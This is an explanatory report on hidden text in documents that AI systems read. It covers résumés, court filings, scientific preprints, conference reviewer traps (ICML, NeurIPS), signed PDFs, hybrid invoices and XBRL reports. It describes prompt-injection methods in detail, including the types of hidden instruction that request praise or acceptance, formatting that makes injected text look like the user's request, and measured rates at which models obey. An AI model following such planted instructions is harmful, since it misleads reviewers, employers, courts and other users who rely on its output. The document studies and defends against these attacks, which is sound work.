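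| Picture comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues call their 1 per cent a conservative lower bound, but the hand checks don't quite support that. The main detector flagged 793 résumés in this sample, of which about 683 were probably real. The picture comparison found 41 more, for a total of 724, which is still fewer than the 793 flagged.

The number could also be much too low. Finding nothing in 100 unflagged résumés is consistent with a rate of up to 3 per cent among the rest, and 3 per cent of 61,151 is about 1,800 résumés. The main detector finds only text that is hard to see, so it would miss an altered mapping table. The true rate may therefore be slightly below 1 per cent or several times higher.

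### Keywords, not commands

The hidden text in the flagged résumés was mostly lists of skills, along with invented experience, qualifications and requirements copied from the job advertisement. Instructions appeared in 9.5 per cent of the flagged résumés in the recent set and 4.3 per cent in the older one. That comes to about 139 résumés, or roughly 1 in 1,400 of those examined.

Not all of the 1 per cent were commands to AI, though people often report the study as if they were. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, an announcement by Duke University, one of the institutions involved, describes the hidden text as instructions designed to trick the system.

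Hidden keywords are an older trick, which applicants used on software that searched résumés for particular words. In the older set, the detector flagged between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent of résumés in every half-year from late 2019, before ChatGPT existed, to late 2023. Some of the keywords may well be true. An applicant who knows a dozen programming languages might hide the list just to keep the page short, and it would not be a hidden claim because it is true.

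The trend is also less dramatic than Duke's description of it as accelerating quickly. In the older set, the rate jumped to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 but fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025, back within its earlier range. In the recent set, it fell from about 1.5 to 1.0 per cent. The estimated number of such résumés in the recent set's source still grew, because total applications grew faster than the rate fell.

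Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of being caught caused the fall, but they did not test either explanation. Applicants could also have switched to methods the detector misses.

The differences between groups are small. In the recent set, the detector flagged:

| Group | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| 15 to 20 years of experience | 1.40% |
| Master's degree | 1.26% |
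| Bachelor's degree | 1.07% |
| PhD | 0.56% |
| Asia | 1.29% |
| Europe | 1.23% |
| North America | 1.01% |

The PhD figure is based on seven people. Technology had by far the most flagged résumés of any industry because it had so many applicants, but its rate was near the average. The researchers warn employers against using the group figures to prejudge applicants, and the gaps between groups are too narrow for the figures to be useful for that.

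Recruiters' own counts are harder to interpret. Greenhouse, another hiring platform, told The Independent that 1 per cent of applications contain "resume hacks", a loosely defined category that includes AI prompts. Greenhouse counts applications rather than applicants, so one person who sends the same résumé to a hundred employers could be counted a hundred times.

The number of cases a company finds can depend considerably on what it counts. Counting only commands would produce far fewer cases than Zhang and colleagues found, while counting all invisible text would produce more. Their detector's false alarms included decorative text and watermark fragments left by conversion software. The Independent presents Greenhouse's figure as the lower of two estimates, and different definitions could explain much of the gap.

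### Does it get anyone an interview?

Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether hidden text helped applicants, because their data do not record who got an interview. They also chose not to test hidden text on working hiring systems, since that could have harmed real applicants. They suggest that hidden keywords may be more reliable than commands because many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then match those fields against the job. A command might be lost in the sorting, while a skill would be placed in the skills field. *ResumeShield* (2026), a later paper, states that the study "reports" that fabricated qualifications are more reliable, but Zhang and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis.

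Laboratory tests do show an effect on rankings. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had language models rank candidates of similar quality and found that adding text to one résumé reliably moved it up. DeepSeek-V3.2 responded strongly to descriptive text and to instructions. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, was mostly unaffected by the descriptive text but did respond to the instructions.

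The advantage of adding text shrank as more candidates did it, because only one candidate can rank first. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it had almost disappeared once about 80 per cent of the résumés contained added text. At the rates that Zhang and colleagues found, an applicant would be close to the most favourable case in the experiment, because hardly any competitors would be using the same trick. But the candidates in the experiment were unusually alike. Where one applicant is clearly better qualified, the small advantage from added text may not change the ranking.

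The only evidence from outside the laboratory is anecdotal. The Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) repeats a Reddit post by a man who had been looking for a job for months without success. He hid a command in his résumé and reported one interview within a day and two more booked for that week. The blog's author comments that nobody knows whether the command led to the interviews. The command's wording is identical to an example that Zhang and colleagues took from a résumé in their data, so applicants are probably copying from one another.

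Employers, by contrast, describe catching applicants who tried it. In *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions*, Srivastava (2026) relays the case of a chief executive who found a hidden prompt in an application for a legal compliance job. Neither kind of story helps much in judging how well the trick works, because applicants have little reason to post about hidden text that did nothing, and employers can only describe the attempts that someone caught.

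### The attempts nobody noticed

Court cases have the same bias. The filings whose contents are known all contained instructions in white text, which is the easiest kind of hidden content to recognise once someone reveals it. A false date in a contract's text layer would be harder to recognise than a line telling an AI model to agree with the plaintiff.

Litigants may also hide content other than instructions. When Zhang and colleagues searched every résumé instead of waiting for someone to notice something, they found that other hidden content outnumbered commands by more than ten to one. The ratio might differ in court filings, because hidden keywords help with software that matches skills to jobs, and lawsuits have no obvious equivalent. Nobody has published a comparable search of court filings.

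The number of known cases also depends on how hard courts look for them. Brazil may have more because more of its lawyers hide text, because its courts use AI more widely, or because the Parauapebas ruling made judges check. The Salvador appeal predates that ruling, so it cannot be an imitation of that case.

Undetected attempts don't appear in the list of sanctions, but the files still exist. Sagin points out that Codex, a national database of Brazilian court records, held about 3.6 billion documents as plain text in 2023, and he argues that any future audit would easily find hidden commands there. He may be right about commands, since an auditor could search for phrases addressed to an artificial intelligence, but a false figure would be much harder to find. Plain text doesn't record which words were white, so the auditor would have to go back to the original files and compare their text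 with what the pages show.

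## What happened when hidden text entered scientific peer review?

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *Positive review only* reported that research papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions to AI systems. The Japan Times gives Nikkei's count as 17 papers, mostly in computer science, with the instructions in white or extremely small type. The papers appeared on arXiv as preprints, which researchers post online before a journal or conference has reviewed them.

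The journal Nature then confirmed such text in at least 18 studies, according to Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*. The magazine traces the idea to a November 2024 social media post by Nvidia researcher Jonathan Lorraine, who suggested that a hidden prompt could protect authors from harsh AI reviews.

TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* describes a December 2025 survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers. More than half said they used AI when assessing papers, and 59 per cent of those used it to write their reports, often against the rules.

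### Lin's 18 manuscripts

Lin searched arXiv on 7 July 2025 for phrases that such instructions might contain. He found 18 papers and sorted their hidden text into four types:

| Type | Papers | What the hidden text requests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Praise, in some cases with no criticism at all |
| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept the paper |
| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
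| Detailed outline | 3 | Specific strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention |

The most sophisticated hidden prompts give the automated system a detailed outline for its review. A review with no criticism might make an editor suspicious, but one that asks for clearer figures and a few more details looks normal. Superinteressante mentions a 186-word set of requirements that fitted into the space after a full stop.

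Most authors were probably copying from one another. Seven of the 18 papers contain exactly the same two sentences, and Lin takes the repeated templates as a sign that the trick spread socially. The dates of the papers on his list also fit the date of Lorraine's post. Eleven are first versions, all posted in 2025, and the other seven are later revisions.

Lin calls his count a lower bound. His searches could find only the wording he expected, and only in papers that were already public. An author could put an instruction in the copy submitted to a conference and remove it before posting the paper online. Lin found no such instructions on four other preprint sites or in published, peer-reviewed papers.

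That last finding is out of date. Retraction Watch's *Give this paper a good review* (2026) reported on 19 November that such prompts had reached published papers. One of these papers appeared in a Taylor & Francis journal, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the publisher retracted it after its authors confirmed inserting instructions for an AI reviewer. When a hidden instruction reaches publication, we know that nobody at the journal removed it, but not whether an AI system obeyed it during review.

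### Were the authors setting a trap?

The authors who responded in 2025 disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. One planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the text as a "counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". This defence has some logic if a conference bans AI reviewing, because reviewers who follow the ban read only the visible text, so the hidden instruction can affect only those who break it.

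Lin replies that a genuine trap would not benefit the person who set it. For example, an author could hide an instruction to review a completely different paper, which would expose a reviewer who used AI without helping the author. The hidden text in the 18 papers instead consistently contained requests for favourable treatment.

Like Elliott's "audit" of the Connecticut court, a hidden request for praise is a poor way to detect AI use, because a reviewer who liked the paper might write the same glowing review. Even an author who felt sure that a chatbot had written the review would lose a favourable review by reporting it.

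The defence also assumes that AI reviewing is always against the rules. Lin cites a study of the top 100 medical journals, which found that 46 per cent prohibited AI in peer review, 32 per cent allowed limited use and 22 per cent gave no guidance. Some conferences now run AI reviews themselves. King and Worthington (2026) note in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AAAI-26 added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers. A hidden request for praise in one of those papers would interfere with the official process without involving a lazy reviewer.

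Lin classes hiding such text as a questionable research practice, which is less serious than fabrication or plagiarism and doesn't require proof of intent. This is sensible for an author who copied a line from social media without much thought, but seems lenient for someone who wrote a 186-word outline of the review they wanted. James Heathers, who investigates research misconduct, told Nature that such authors were using other people's dishonesty as a weapon for their own advantage. By his description, the reviewer may also be dishonest, but that doesn't excuse the author.

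### Did the instructions work?

Collu, Salviati and colleagues tested several kinds of hidden instruction in *Publish to Perish* (August 2025). Keuper tested many more papers in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (September 2025). Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin ran the largest test, published in *Scientometrics* in July 2026 and described by Search Engine Journal.

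| Study | Papers | Systems | How the text reached the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collu and colleagues | 26 rejected conference papers | GPT-4o; smaller tests on o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | Hidden in the PDF |
| Keuper | 1,000 conference submissions | Ten models | Added after extraction |
| Torrielli and colleagues | 100 papers | ChatGPT and Gemini | Hidden in the paper |

Collu and colleagues took the papers they tested from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its rejected submissions. They collected four realistic review requests from researchers and uploaded the papers by hand. In the main tests, they ran each attack with each request ten times on GPT-4o and o3, 20 times on Gemini and five times on Claude. GPT-4o reviewed all 26 papers, while the other three models received two each. They tested Claude with only one type of attack, which did not ask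 for praise.

Two of the hidden instructions asked for a favourable review. The average ratings, out of 10, were:

| Model | Papers | No hidden text | First instruction | Second instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.9 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| o3 | 2 | 6.4 | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.2 |

The researchers also tested five of the instructions that authors had used, on GPT-4o with two of the papers. The instructions had no measurable effect on the ratings. At least some authors in the 2025 scandal may therefore have risked their reputations without improving their ratings, although this test covers only one model.

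Keuper asked ten models to review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, with a sentence added that called the paper either really good or really bad. The table gives the share of papers that five of the models rated as acceptable:

| Model | Nothing added | "Good paper" added | "Bad paper" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
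| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

Torrielli and colleagues tested five families of hidden text in three positions in the document, with five repeated runs, producing 42,000 outputs. Each family presumably had several versions, since one version of each would have produced only 15,000. Instructions to praise the paper, to refuse to review it, or to send the reviewer to a web address all worked more than 98 per cent of the time on both ChatGPT and Gemini. Instructions to leave a hidden mark in the review worked 94 per cent of the time on ChatGPT and 88 per cent on Gemini.

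*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, which appears to be an earlier version of the study, gives lower rates. In its 5,600 experiments, ChatGPT followed hidden instructions in 78 per cent of cases and Gemini in 86 per cent.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the models already gave high ratings. GPT-4o gave papers that a conference had rejected an average of almost 8 out of 10, so a hidden request for praise could add only about two points. In Keuper's test, 43 per cent of human reviewers' ratings were on the accepting side, compared with 99 per cent of Mistral Medium's, even though the model's prompt stated that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of papers. A hidden request for praise raised Mistral Medium's share only to 100 per cent, but the opposite instruction lowered it to zero, so the small rise understates how much the added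 sentence could influence the model.

Likewise, the Turin study's 98 per cent figure for praise is hard to interpret without knowing how often the two services would have praised the papers anyway. The figures for refusals and web addresses are better evidence, because an AI reviewer wouldn't normally refuse or include a web address.

Studies also measure different outcomes. According to Journal Metrics, an experiment in *JAMA Network Open* found that hidden text raised acceptance rates from 0 per cent to between 99.2 and 100 per cent. The hidden text asked AI models to recommend acceptance without revision. If the researchers counted only those recommendations as acceptances, the starting rate of 0 per cent is less surprising, because reviewers nearly always want some changes.

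The wording of the hidden text also matters a great deal. Collu and colleagues added formatting marks, absent from the real preprints, that made the hidden text look like part of the reviewer's own request. When they removed the marks from an instruction to leave a trace in the review, its success rate fell from 90 to 0 per cent on one paper and from 95 to 5 per cent on the other. The reviewer's request matters too. Lin found that hidden prompts did not change the output when he explicitly asked for critical comments.

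One of Collu and colleagues' instructions was to mention an irrelevant mathematical theorem. GPT-4o followed it 80 per cent of the time in a highly theoretical paper and 3 per cent of the time in a paper with little theory. Planted content may therefore succeed more often when it fits the document around it, which would make a plausible false figure in a contract harder to catch.

*Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, illustrates how fragile a single result can be. ChatGPT identified an affected preprint as one of those in the news and called its hidden text "a significant integrity violation". After the hidden text was slightly reworded, ChatGPT gave a far more enthusiastic assessment of the paper.

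Finally, the hidden text has to reach the model. Keuper's main experiment skipped this step because he added his sentence to text that software had already extracted. His results show how a model responds to an instruction it receives, but not how often an instruction hidden in a PDF would reach it. He separately tested whether models could read white text and tiny text. ChatGPT read both, but Gemini's web service read neither, apparently because it worked from images of the pages.

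This result seems to conflict with the other two studies, in which Gemini followed hidden instructions. File length could explain the difference, since Gemini's web chat lost its protection in Liu and Ming's tests when the documents were much longer. Google may also have changed its software between the tests.

Three of Keuper's models hardly reacted to the added sentence in either direction, but they often failed to follow the request for a review too. Between 56 and 70 per cent of the time, they returned ratings that don't exist on the ICLR scale. Keuper speculates that the ability to follow instructions precisely makes a model vulnerable to planted ones.

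### Do newer models resist?

Newer models have replaced all the commercial models that Collu and Keuper tested, and they seem better at resisting crude requests for high marks. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had AI models grade 72 student papers and 72 research papers in about 40,000 trials. The researchers anchored the scores towards the middle of the scale, which left room for hidden text to raise them.

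| Model | Effect of hidden requests for full marks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost none |
| GPT-5.2 | Small, with no practical importance |
| Gemini 3 Pro | More than 10 percentage points in some conditions |
| GPT-4o mini | Nearly 20 percentage points on average |

Gemini was vulnerable mainly to a long, forceful paragraph near the beginning or middle of a research paper. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, was included for comparison, but cheap models like it appeal to anyone with thousands of documents to assess.

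The three newer models resisted the hidden instructions but flagged them in only 1.4 per cent of trials, so an editor who relied on them for warnings would learn of about one manipulated paper in 70. Howard's quiz experiment, in which both assistants flagged the hidden question, may have been an unusually favourable case.

Current models still follow some hidden instructions. Wanjura and colleagues used simple ones that openly demanded perfect scores, which models can learn to ignore. Shortly before the 2026 submission deadline for ICML, another machine-learning conference, its organisers tested a much more innocuous request, to include two particular phrases in the review. Most of the leading models they tried complied more than 80 per cent of the time.

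### How ICML caught its reviewers

ICML was testing models because it planned to hide instructions in its own papers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' official statement, explains what they did and why.

The conference had two policies for reviewers. Policy A banned all use of language models, while Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and to polish the wording of a review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either, so everyone under it had agreed not to use a language model.

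The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added text to the PDF that a human reader would not see, instructing a language model to include both phrases in its review. If a Policy A reviewer uploaded the paper to a chatbot and pasted in the answer, the review would probably contain the two phrases.

The results were:

| Outcome | Number |
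|---|---|
| Policy A reviews that the method detected | 795, about 1% of all reviews |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Detected reviewers who were the designated reviewer for a submission | 398 |
| Papers rejected as a result | 497, about 2% of submissions |
| Reviewers caught in more than half of their reviews | 51 |

The organisers deleted the detected reviews. They also removed the 51 worst offenders from the reviewer pool, along with everything those people had written.

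The 1 per cent figure understates how many people broke the rule, because it is a share of all reviews, including those under Policy B, where some use of AI was allowed. The method also missed anyone who rewrote the chatbot's answer, noticed the hidden text, or used a model that ignored it. The trap was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, so many of the people caught must have been unaware of it or extremely careless.

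### How ICML limited false accusations

Programs that detect AI writing by its style can flag people who naturally write that way. Collu and colleagues cite one method for spotting AI-written reviews that wrongly flagged over 20 per cent. ICML instead searched reviews for two phrases that the organisers had chosen at random, so the chance of an accidental match depended mostly on which phrases were drawn and very little on the reviewer's style.

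Suppose an honest review happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary. Those ten phrases form 45 pairs, and the dictionary as a whole contains about 14.4 billion:

170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

The chance that the organisers drew one of those 45 pairs for that paper is about 1 in 320 million. ICML had many thousands of reviews to check, which makes a coincidence more likely, but the organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 1 in 10,000.

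The calculation accounts only for coincidental matches. A careful human reviewer might also find the hidden text and quote it in a warning to the organisers, so a person inspected every flagged review to rule this out. The organisers said a match shows that the reviewer used a language model at some point, but that they were not judging the quality of the review or the reviewer's intentions.

The penalties are harder to defend than the detection. ICML required authors to nominate a qualified reviewer for each paper, and warned that it might reject all papers by anyone who failed in their reviewing duty. This gives authors a strong reason to choose a reliable colleague, but co-authors who had followed every rule could lose a paper because of one teammate's conduct.

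### NeurIPS and the reviewer who blamed the authors

NeurIPS also used hidden prompts in 2026, after Nihar Shah, who was ICML's scientific integrity chair, shared the method with the NeurIPS organisers. NeurIPS reviewers may use chatbots for background research but may not upload the papers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes what happened when some reviewers found the prompts.

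Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, sometimes converts the PDFs he reviews to Word documents, which made hidden text visible in one paper. He assumed its authors had put the text there and initially rejected the paper. He changed his mind only after he found a prompt in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing the subject on Reddit. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four papers assigned to her and in the version of her own paper that NeurIPS had prepared for its reviewers.

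Auer's mistake was reasonable, because reviewers had learned from a year of news reports that hidden prompts were a sign of dishonest authors, and ICLR had explicitly banned manipulative ones. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who contact it not to penalise a paper for the prompts, but this does not help the authors if a reviewer rejects the paper without asking.

The known NeurIPS phrases also look like weaker evidence than a random pair from a very large dictionary, because they include "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer could easily write. The organisers may combine phrases in a way that solves this problem, but they declined to discuss details, arguing that publicity would make the method less effective.

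### Traps in classrooms

Before conferences used the technique, teachers were hiding requests for giveaway words in assignments, such as "Frankenstein" and "banana" in Lin's examples. These requests are better traps than the ones in the preprints because the teacher gains nothing from the words. They are much cruder than ICML's because the teacher chooses the words and nobody calculates the chance of a coincidence. "Frankenstein" would be weak evidence in an essay on Gothic novels, for example, because a student could easily mention it anyway.

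A student who wrote everything without AI can also be caught. If they listen to the assignment through a screen reader, they may hear the extra sentence and take it for a requirement.

*TrapDoc* (Jin et al., 2025) adds imperceptible text to a document so that a language model gives a plausible but wrong answer. The aim is to discourage people from handing homework and sensitive documents to AI without engaging with them. In effect, this is a hidden-claim attack with an educational purpose. It would punish a student who cheats, but it would equally mislead someone with permission to use AI, and both might never find out why the answer was wrong.

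### Should institutions set such traps?

The main argument for hidden phrases is that they detect delegation itself. ICML's phrases show that someone gave a particular file to a language model and used what came back, which the reviewers had agreed not to do. This is difficult to establish from a review's style, and asking the reviewer relies on an honest answer. Shah says researchers gave the strategy "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews.

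Auer objects that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. ICML's reviewers had chosen or accepted a specific rule, which makes checking them less insulting. A deeper problem is that the institution is altering other people's papers and sending out split-view documents under their names. ICML put the hidden text in every submission, including those assigned to Policy B reviewers, who were allowed to use a language model to understand the papers. The conference took no action against those reviewers, but it gave their language models instructions that the reviewers could not see.

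Conferences also have a conflict of interest, because the trap works only while AI services continue to read text that people can't see. If the companies fixed this, dishonest authors could no longer use hidden instructions, but the conferences' detector would also stop working.

ICML's version seems defensible, mainly because the hidden request was harmless, the reviewers had consented to the rule, and a person checked each match. A trap that feeds the user false information does not seem defensible. The case for secrecy is weak, because ICML caught 506 reviewers even though news of its method was public for nearly the whole review period. NeurIPS could probably have told its reviewers about the hidden text and still caught many of those who broke the rules. Auer would then have known not to blame the authors.

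## What can institutions no longer rely on when the two versions differ?

When a company approves a contract, files it and later argues about it, everyone involved assumes that the file shows every reader the same content. If it doesn't, approvals, archives and hearings can become unreliable, blame can be misplaced, and honest senders can be treated unfairly.

### Approvals

An approval applies to the whole file, so it can cover text the approver never saw, such as the number 30 in the contract the manager approved.

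This has happened outside the laboratory. The Taylor & Francis journal mentioned earlier published a paper containing instructions for an AI reviewer, so it accepted those instructions along with the research. No similar case involving a contract or payment seems to be public.

### Archives

Archives normally keep the file but not the text the software extracted from it, and most users cannot save that text themselves.

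Suppose that two years after the missed deadline, the customer wants to show why its calendar had the wrong date. It uploads the archived contract to the same AI service, which now uses a different extractor and returns "90 days". The file's checksum still matches, and the only trace of the 30-day figure is an old summary that looks like a mistake.

No dispute of this kind is on record, so the failure is inferred, but services do change in this way. In Liu and Ming's tests, GPT-5.5 did not repeat three kinds of hidden text that GPT-5.4 had repeated. An investigator who ran such a file through the newer model could not reproduce the error. The customer would need to have kept the exact text or page images that the model received, along with the date and software version.

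### Blame

When someone discovers the error, they will probably suspect the manager who approved the summary or the company that sells the assistant. The supplier can point to a page that gives the correct figure.

Sabr Research's *Stealth Content Injection in LLMs* (2026) describes a legal memo whose visible text advised caution because the evidence was circumstantial. Hidden text added invented forensic evidence of liability, which changed Claude Haiku 4.5's assessment of the case. A lawyer who compared the assessment with the visible memo could easily mistake the effect of the hidden text for overconfidence by the AI, and might well complain to the AI company. The demonstration is weak evidence of how often this works, since Sabr Research sells security services, used one model and doesn't report the number of trials.

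Nobody appears to have documented a case in which an employee or an AI company took the blame for a sender's hidden text. Such cases would be hard to find, because an organisation that blamed the AI would probably have recorded an AI error and closed the matter.

### The right to answer

Hidden text addressed to a judge's software gives the opposing party no chance to respond, which is why the Connecticut court compared it to an ex parte communication.

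Schlegel imagines less conspicuous uses of hidden text than asking to win. A litigant might add an invisible sentence so that a court's case management system treats a defective brief as compliant, or a case as urgent. An opponent can appeal against the reasoning in a ruling, but may never learn why another case moved ahead in the queue. A bidder for a public contract could similarly give an earlier delivery date in text that only the scoring software reads.

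In the Brazilian and American cases, people used hidden text to try to address a reader's AI system. No ruling is known to have changed because of it.

### Honest senders

Ordinary files also contain mismatches between the visible page and the text layer, so an institution that treats every mismatch as fraud will accuse honest people. If a supplier's scanning software misreads 90 as 30, the file contains the same two figures as one in which a supplier planted the 30. The honest supplier may never have looked at the text layer, but would have to explain the software's error.

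Sören Auer initially rejected a NeurIPS paper over hidden text that the conference itself had inserted, which shows that misplaced suspicion can do harm. That text was deliberate, so the risk to people whose files contain accidental mismatches remains an inference. Accidental mismatches also give dishonest senders an excuse, because a supplier who planted a mismatched number can blame the scanner.

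### What a signature covers

"What you see is what you sign" is a design principle for digital signatures. Signing software should show people exactly what their signature will cover, so that nobody can hold them to text they did not see. The principle is hard to apply when an online service signs files automatically, because no person looks at the page.

To sign a file digitally, software calculates a short fingerprint from a defined part of the file's bytes and signs that fingerprint with the signer's private key. Anyone can later check whether those bytes have changed, but the check does not show what the page looks like.

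Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021), in *Shadow Attacks*, showed how an attacker could change what a signed PDF displays without invalidating its signature. The attacker hides content in the document before it is signed, then reveals that content after getting the signed file back. In one example, the signer approves a donation form showing Unicef's name and bank details. The next person to open the form sees the attacker's details, and the software still reports a valid signature.

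The attacks were possible because PDFs allow additions after signing. When two companies sign a contract, for example, the software appends the second signature without changing the bytes covered by the first. Comments are added in the same way. PDF viewers therefore have to check whether additions are harmless, and the attacks changed the page with additions that the viewers accepted.

The researchers tested 29 viewers:

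| Result | Viewers |
|---|---|
| At least one attack succeeded without an extra warning | 16 |
| The viewer gave the same warning for permitted and forbidden changes | 10 |
| No attack succeeded | 3 |

Adobe Acrobat Reader and Foxit Reader were among the 16. The 29 viewers represent 19 programs, with Windows, Mac and Linux versions counted separately. The three unaffected viewers, all on Macs, marked the signature invalid after any addition to the file. This stopped the attacks, but it would also invalidate the first signature on a contract when a second person legitimately signed it.

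Germany's federal cybersecurity agency helped the researchers report the problems to the companies. Seven months later, on 7 December 2020, the researchers tested the latest versions and found that 15 of the 26 affected viewers were fixed. Of the 11 still affected, five had received no update. These results are almost six years old and do not show which viewers are safe today.

Fixes from Adobe and PDF Architect suggest that a viewer can follow the PDF standard and still be secure, although Mainka and colleagues argue that it has to choose between the two. Both vendors said their software now compares the document with and without the later additions. In principle, this comparison can accept a second signature and still reject a changed bank account.

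One attack creates a split-view document after signing by replacing a font. A person reading the page then sees a different account number, while software, or anyone who copies the number, still gets the one the signer approved. Adobe's viewers recognised this change as unauthorised but missed others.

None of these fixes would help the customer with the 90-day contract. The supplier put the 30 in the file before anyone signed, and nobody changed the file afterwards, so the signature is valid and comparing the signed and current versions would find no difference. The signature covers both the 90 on the page and the 30 in the mapping table. A "signature valid" message might even make the manager less likely to check the summary.

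The signature can still prove that the 30 was already in the file when the supplier signed, which would make it harder for the supplier to blame the customer's software. It can't show whether the supplier knew about the 30.

### Invoices with two official parts

ZUGFeRD, a German invoice format, and Factur-X, its French counterpart, put two versions of an invoice in one PDF file. People read the page, while accounting software reads an XML file inside the PDF that labels each value, for example as the invoice number or the amount of tax. Such a hybrid invoice becomes a split-view document only if the two versions disagree about something that matters.

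*Ausstellung von Rechnungen nach § 14 UStG* (2024), a letter from Germany's federal finance ministry (Bundesministerium der Finanzen) to the state tax authorities, explained that mandatory electronic invoicing would reverse the country's practice of giving priority to the human-readable page. Since 1 January 2025, an electronic invoice has counted as readable if a machine can process it, whereas the earlier test was whether a person could read it.

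A second letter, Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Einführung der obligatorischen elektronischen Rechnung bei Umsätzen zwischen inländischen Unternehmern* (2025), sets out the current rule. If the structured data and the page disagree, the structured data prevail. Electronic invoicing is required for most sales between businesses in Germany, with transitional arrangements until the end of 2027.

Suppose a supplier sends this invoice:

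| Part of the file | Net price | VAT at 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | €1,000 | €190 |
| Page | €10,000 | €1,900 |

The buyer can reclaim VAT only on the basis of the structured data, so at most €190. The page may count as a further invoice because it shows a different amount of tax. The tax office would then have to examine it under section 14c of the German VAT Act, which can make a business liable for tax simply because it stated that tax on an invoice. Suppliers therefore have a good reason to make the two parts match, since they could owe tax because of a page that gives the buyer no right to a refund.

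The rule allows small differences with a technical cause, such as rounding or a shortened description on the page. The page doesn't count as a separate invoice because of them, as long as it is still essentially a copy of the structured data.

Under this rule, a clerk who approves the invoice by reading the page is checking the version that doesn't prevail when the two differ. The clerk should instead read the XML through a display program, because raw XML is unsuitable for checking by eye.

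For VAT purposes, a business has to keep its invoices for eight years, including at least the structured part in its original form. The archive will contain the data the accounting software used. But if the business keeps only the structured part, it may later be unable to show the page the clerk approved.

A technical fault that the reader cannot see could make an invoice's visible page authoritative again. If the structured data contain format errors and fail the legal requirements, the whole file counts as an ordinary invoice, which must be readable by a person. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen recommends validation software, which can find format errors and some contradictions within the data. The software may still miss a wrong tax rate, and the recipient remains responsible for checking the invoice.

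The same letter defines an intact invoice as one whose required details did not change during or after transmission. An invoice that contained two different totals from the start could meet this definition, just as the supplier's contract can have a valid signature.

This is a tax rule, so it doesn't settle how much the buyer owes the supplier, which depends on their contract. It also doesn't mention a third version, the text an AI assistant might extract from the PDF page. An assistant that uses this text may read neither the XML nor the page as drawn, so its answer could differ from both official parts.

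### Company reports with tagged figures

Listed companies in the European Union and the United States publish annual reports in inline XBRL, a kind of web page with invisible labels around the figures. If the report shows revenue of 250, software reads the label "revenue" and takes the same 250 that people see. There are fewer ways for the two versions to differ than in a hybrid invoice, because the figure doesn't have to appear twice in the file.

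The labels can still change what the figure means. A table headed "in millions" needs a label that makes the software multiply by a million. If the company leaves the label out, investors read €250 million and a database records €250. A label can also turn a positive number into a negative one.

The format also has a hidden section, where a company can put values that the page doesn't display. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, has told companies not to use this section for facts that they could label in the visible text. If software can't convert the displayed form of a fact, the company may put the value in the hidden section but must link it to the visible passage, so that an investor or auditor can compare the two. This rule limits the use of hidden values and makes them easier to check, whereas the German invoice rule decides which part prevails after a mismatch.

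### Which version should count?

There seems to be no comparable rule for ordinary contracts, résumés or court filings that an AI service reads. The approaches used in the three areas would each solve part of the problem:

| Approach | Existing example | What it settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one authoritative version | Hybrid invoices | Which figure has legal effect | People may act on the other version |
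| Bind the versions together | Inline XBRL; signatures bind only the file | That the figures share a source, or that the file is unchanged | Wrong labels, or a mismatch present from the start |
| Require a consistency check | Linked hidden values in inline XBRL | Whether the versions agree before someone acts | Who checks, and which differences matter |

Naming an authoritative version would not necessarily protect the victim. If the page prevailed in the contract example, the notice period would be 90 days and the customer's notice would be too late, which is what a dishonest supplier wants. If the machine version prevailed, 30 days' notice would be enough, but a supplier who knew this could reverse the figures and deceive a customer who read the page. Under either rule, the supplier can put the false figure in whichever version the customer is likely to use.

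Extracted text is a poor choice for the authoritative version of a document because different programs can extract different text from the same PDF. Germany can give priority to the structured part of an invoice because a European standard defines what its fields mean. For an ordinary contract, the visible page is the more stable choice, although PDF viewers sometimes display the same file differently.

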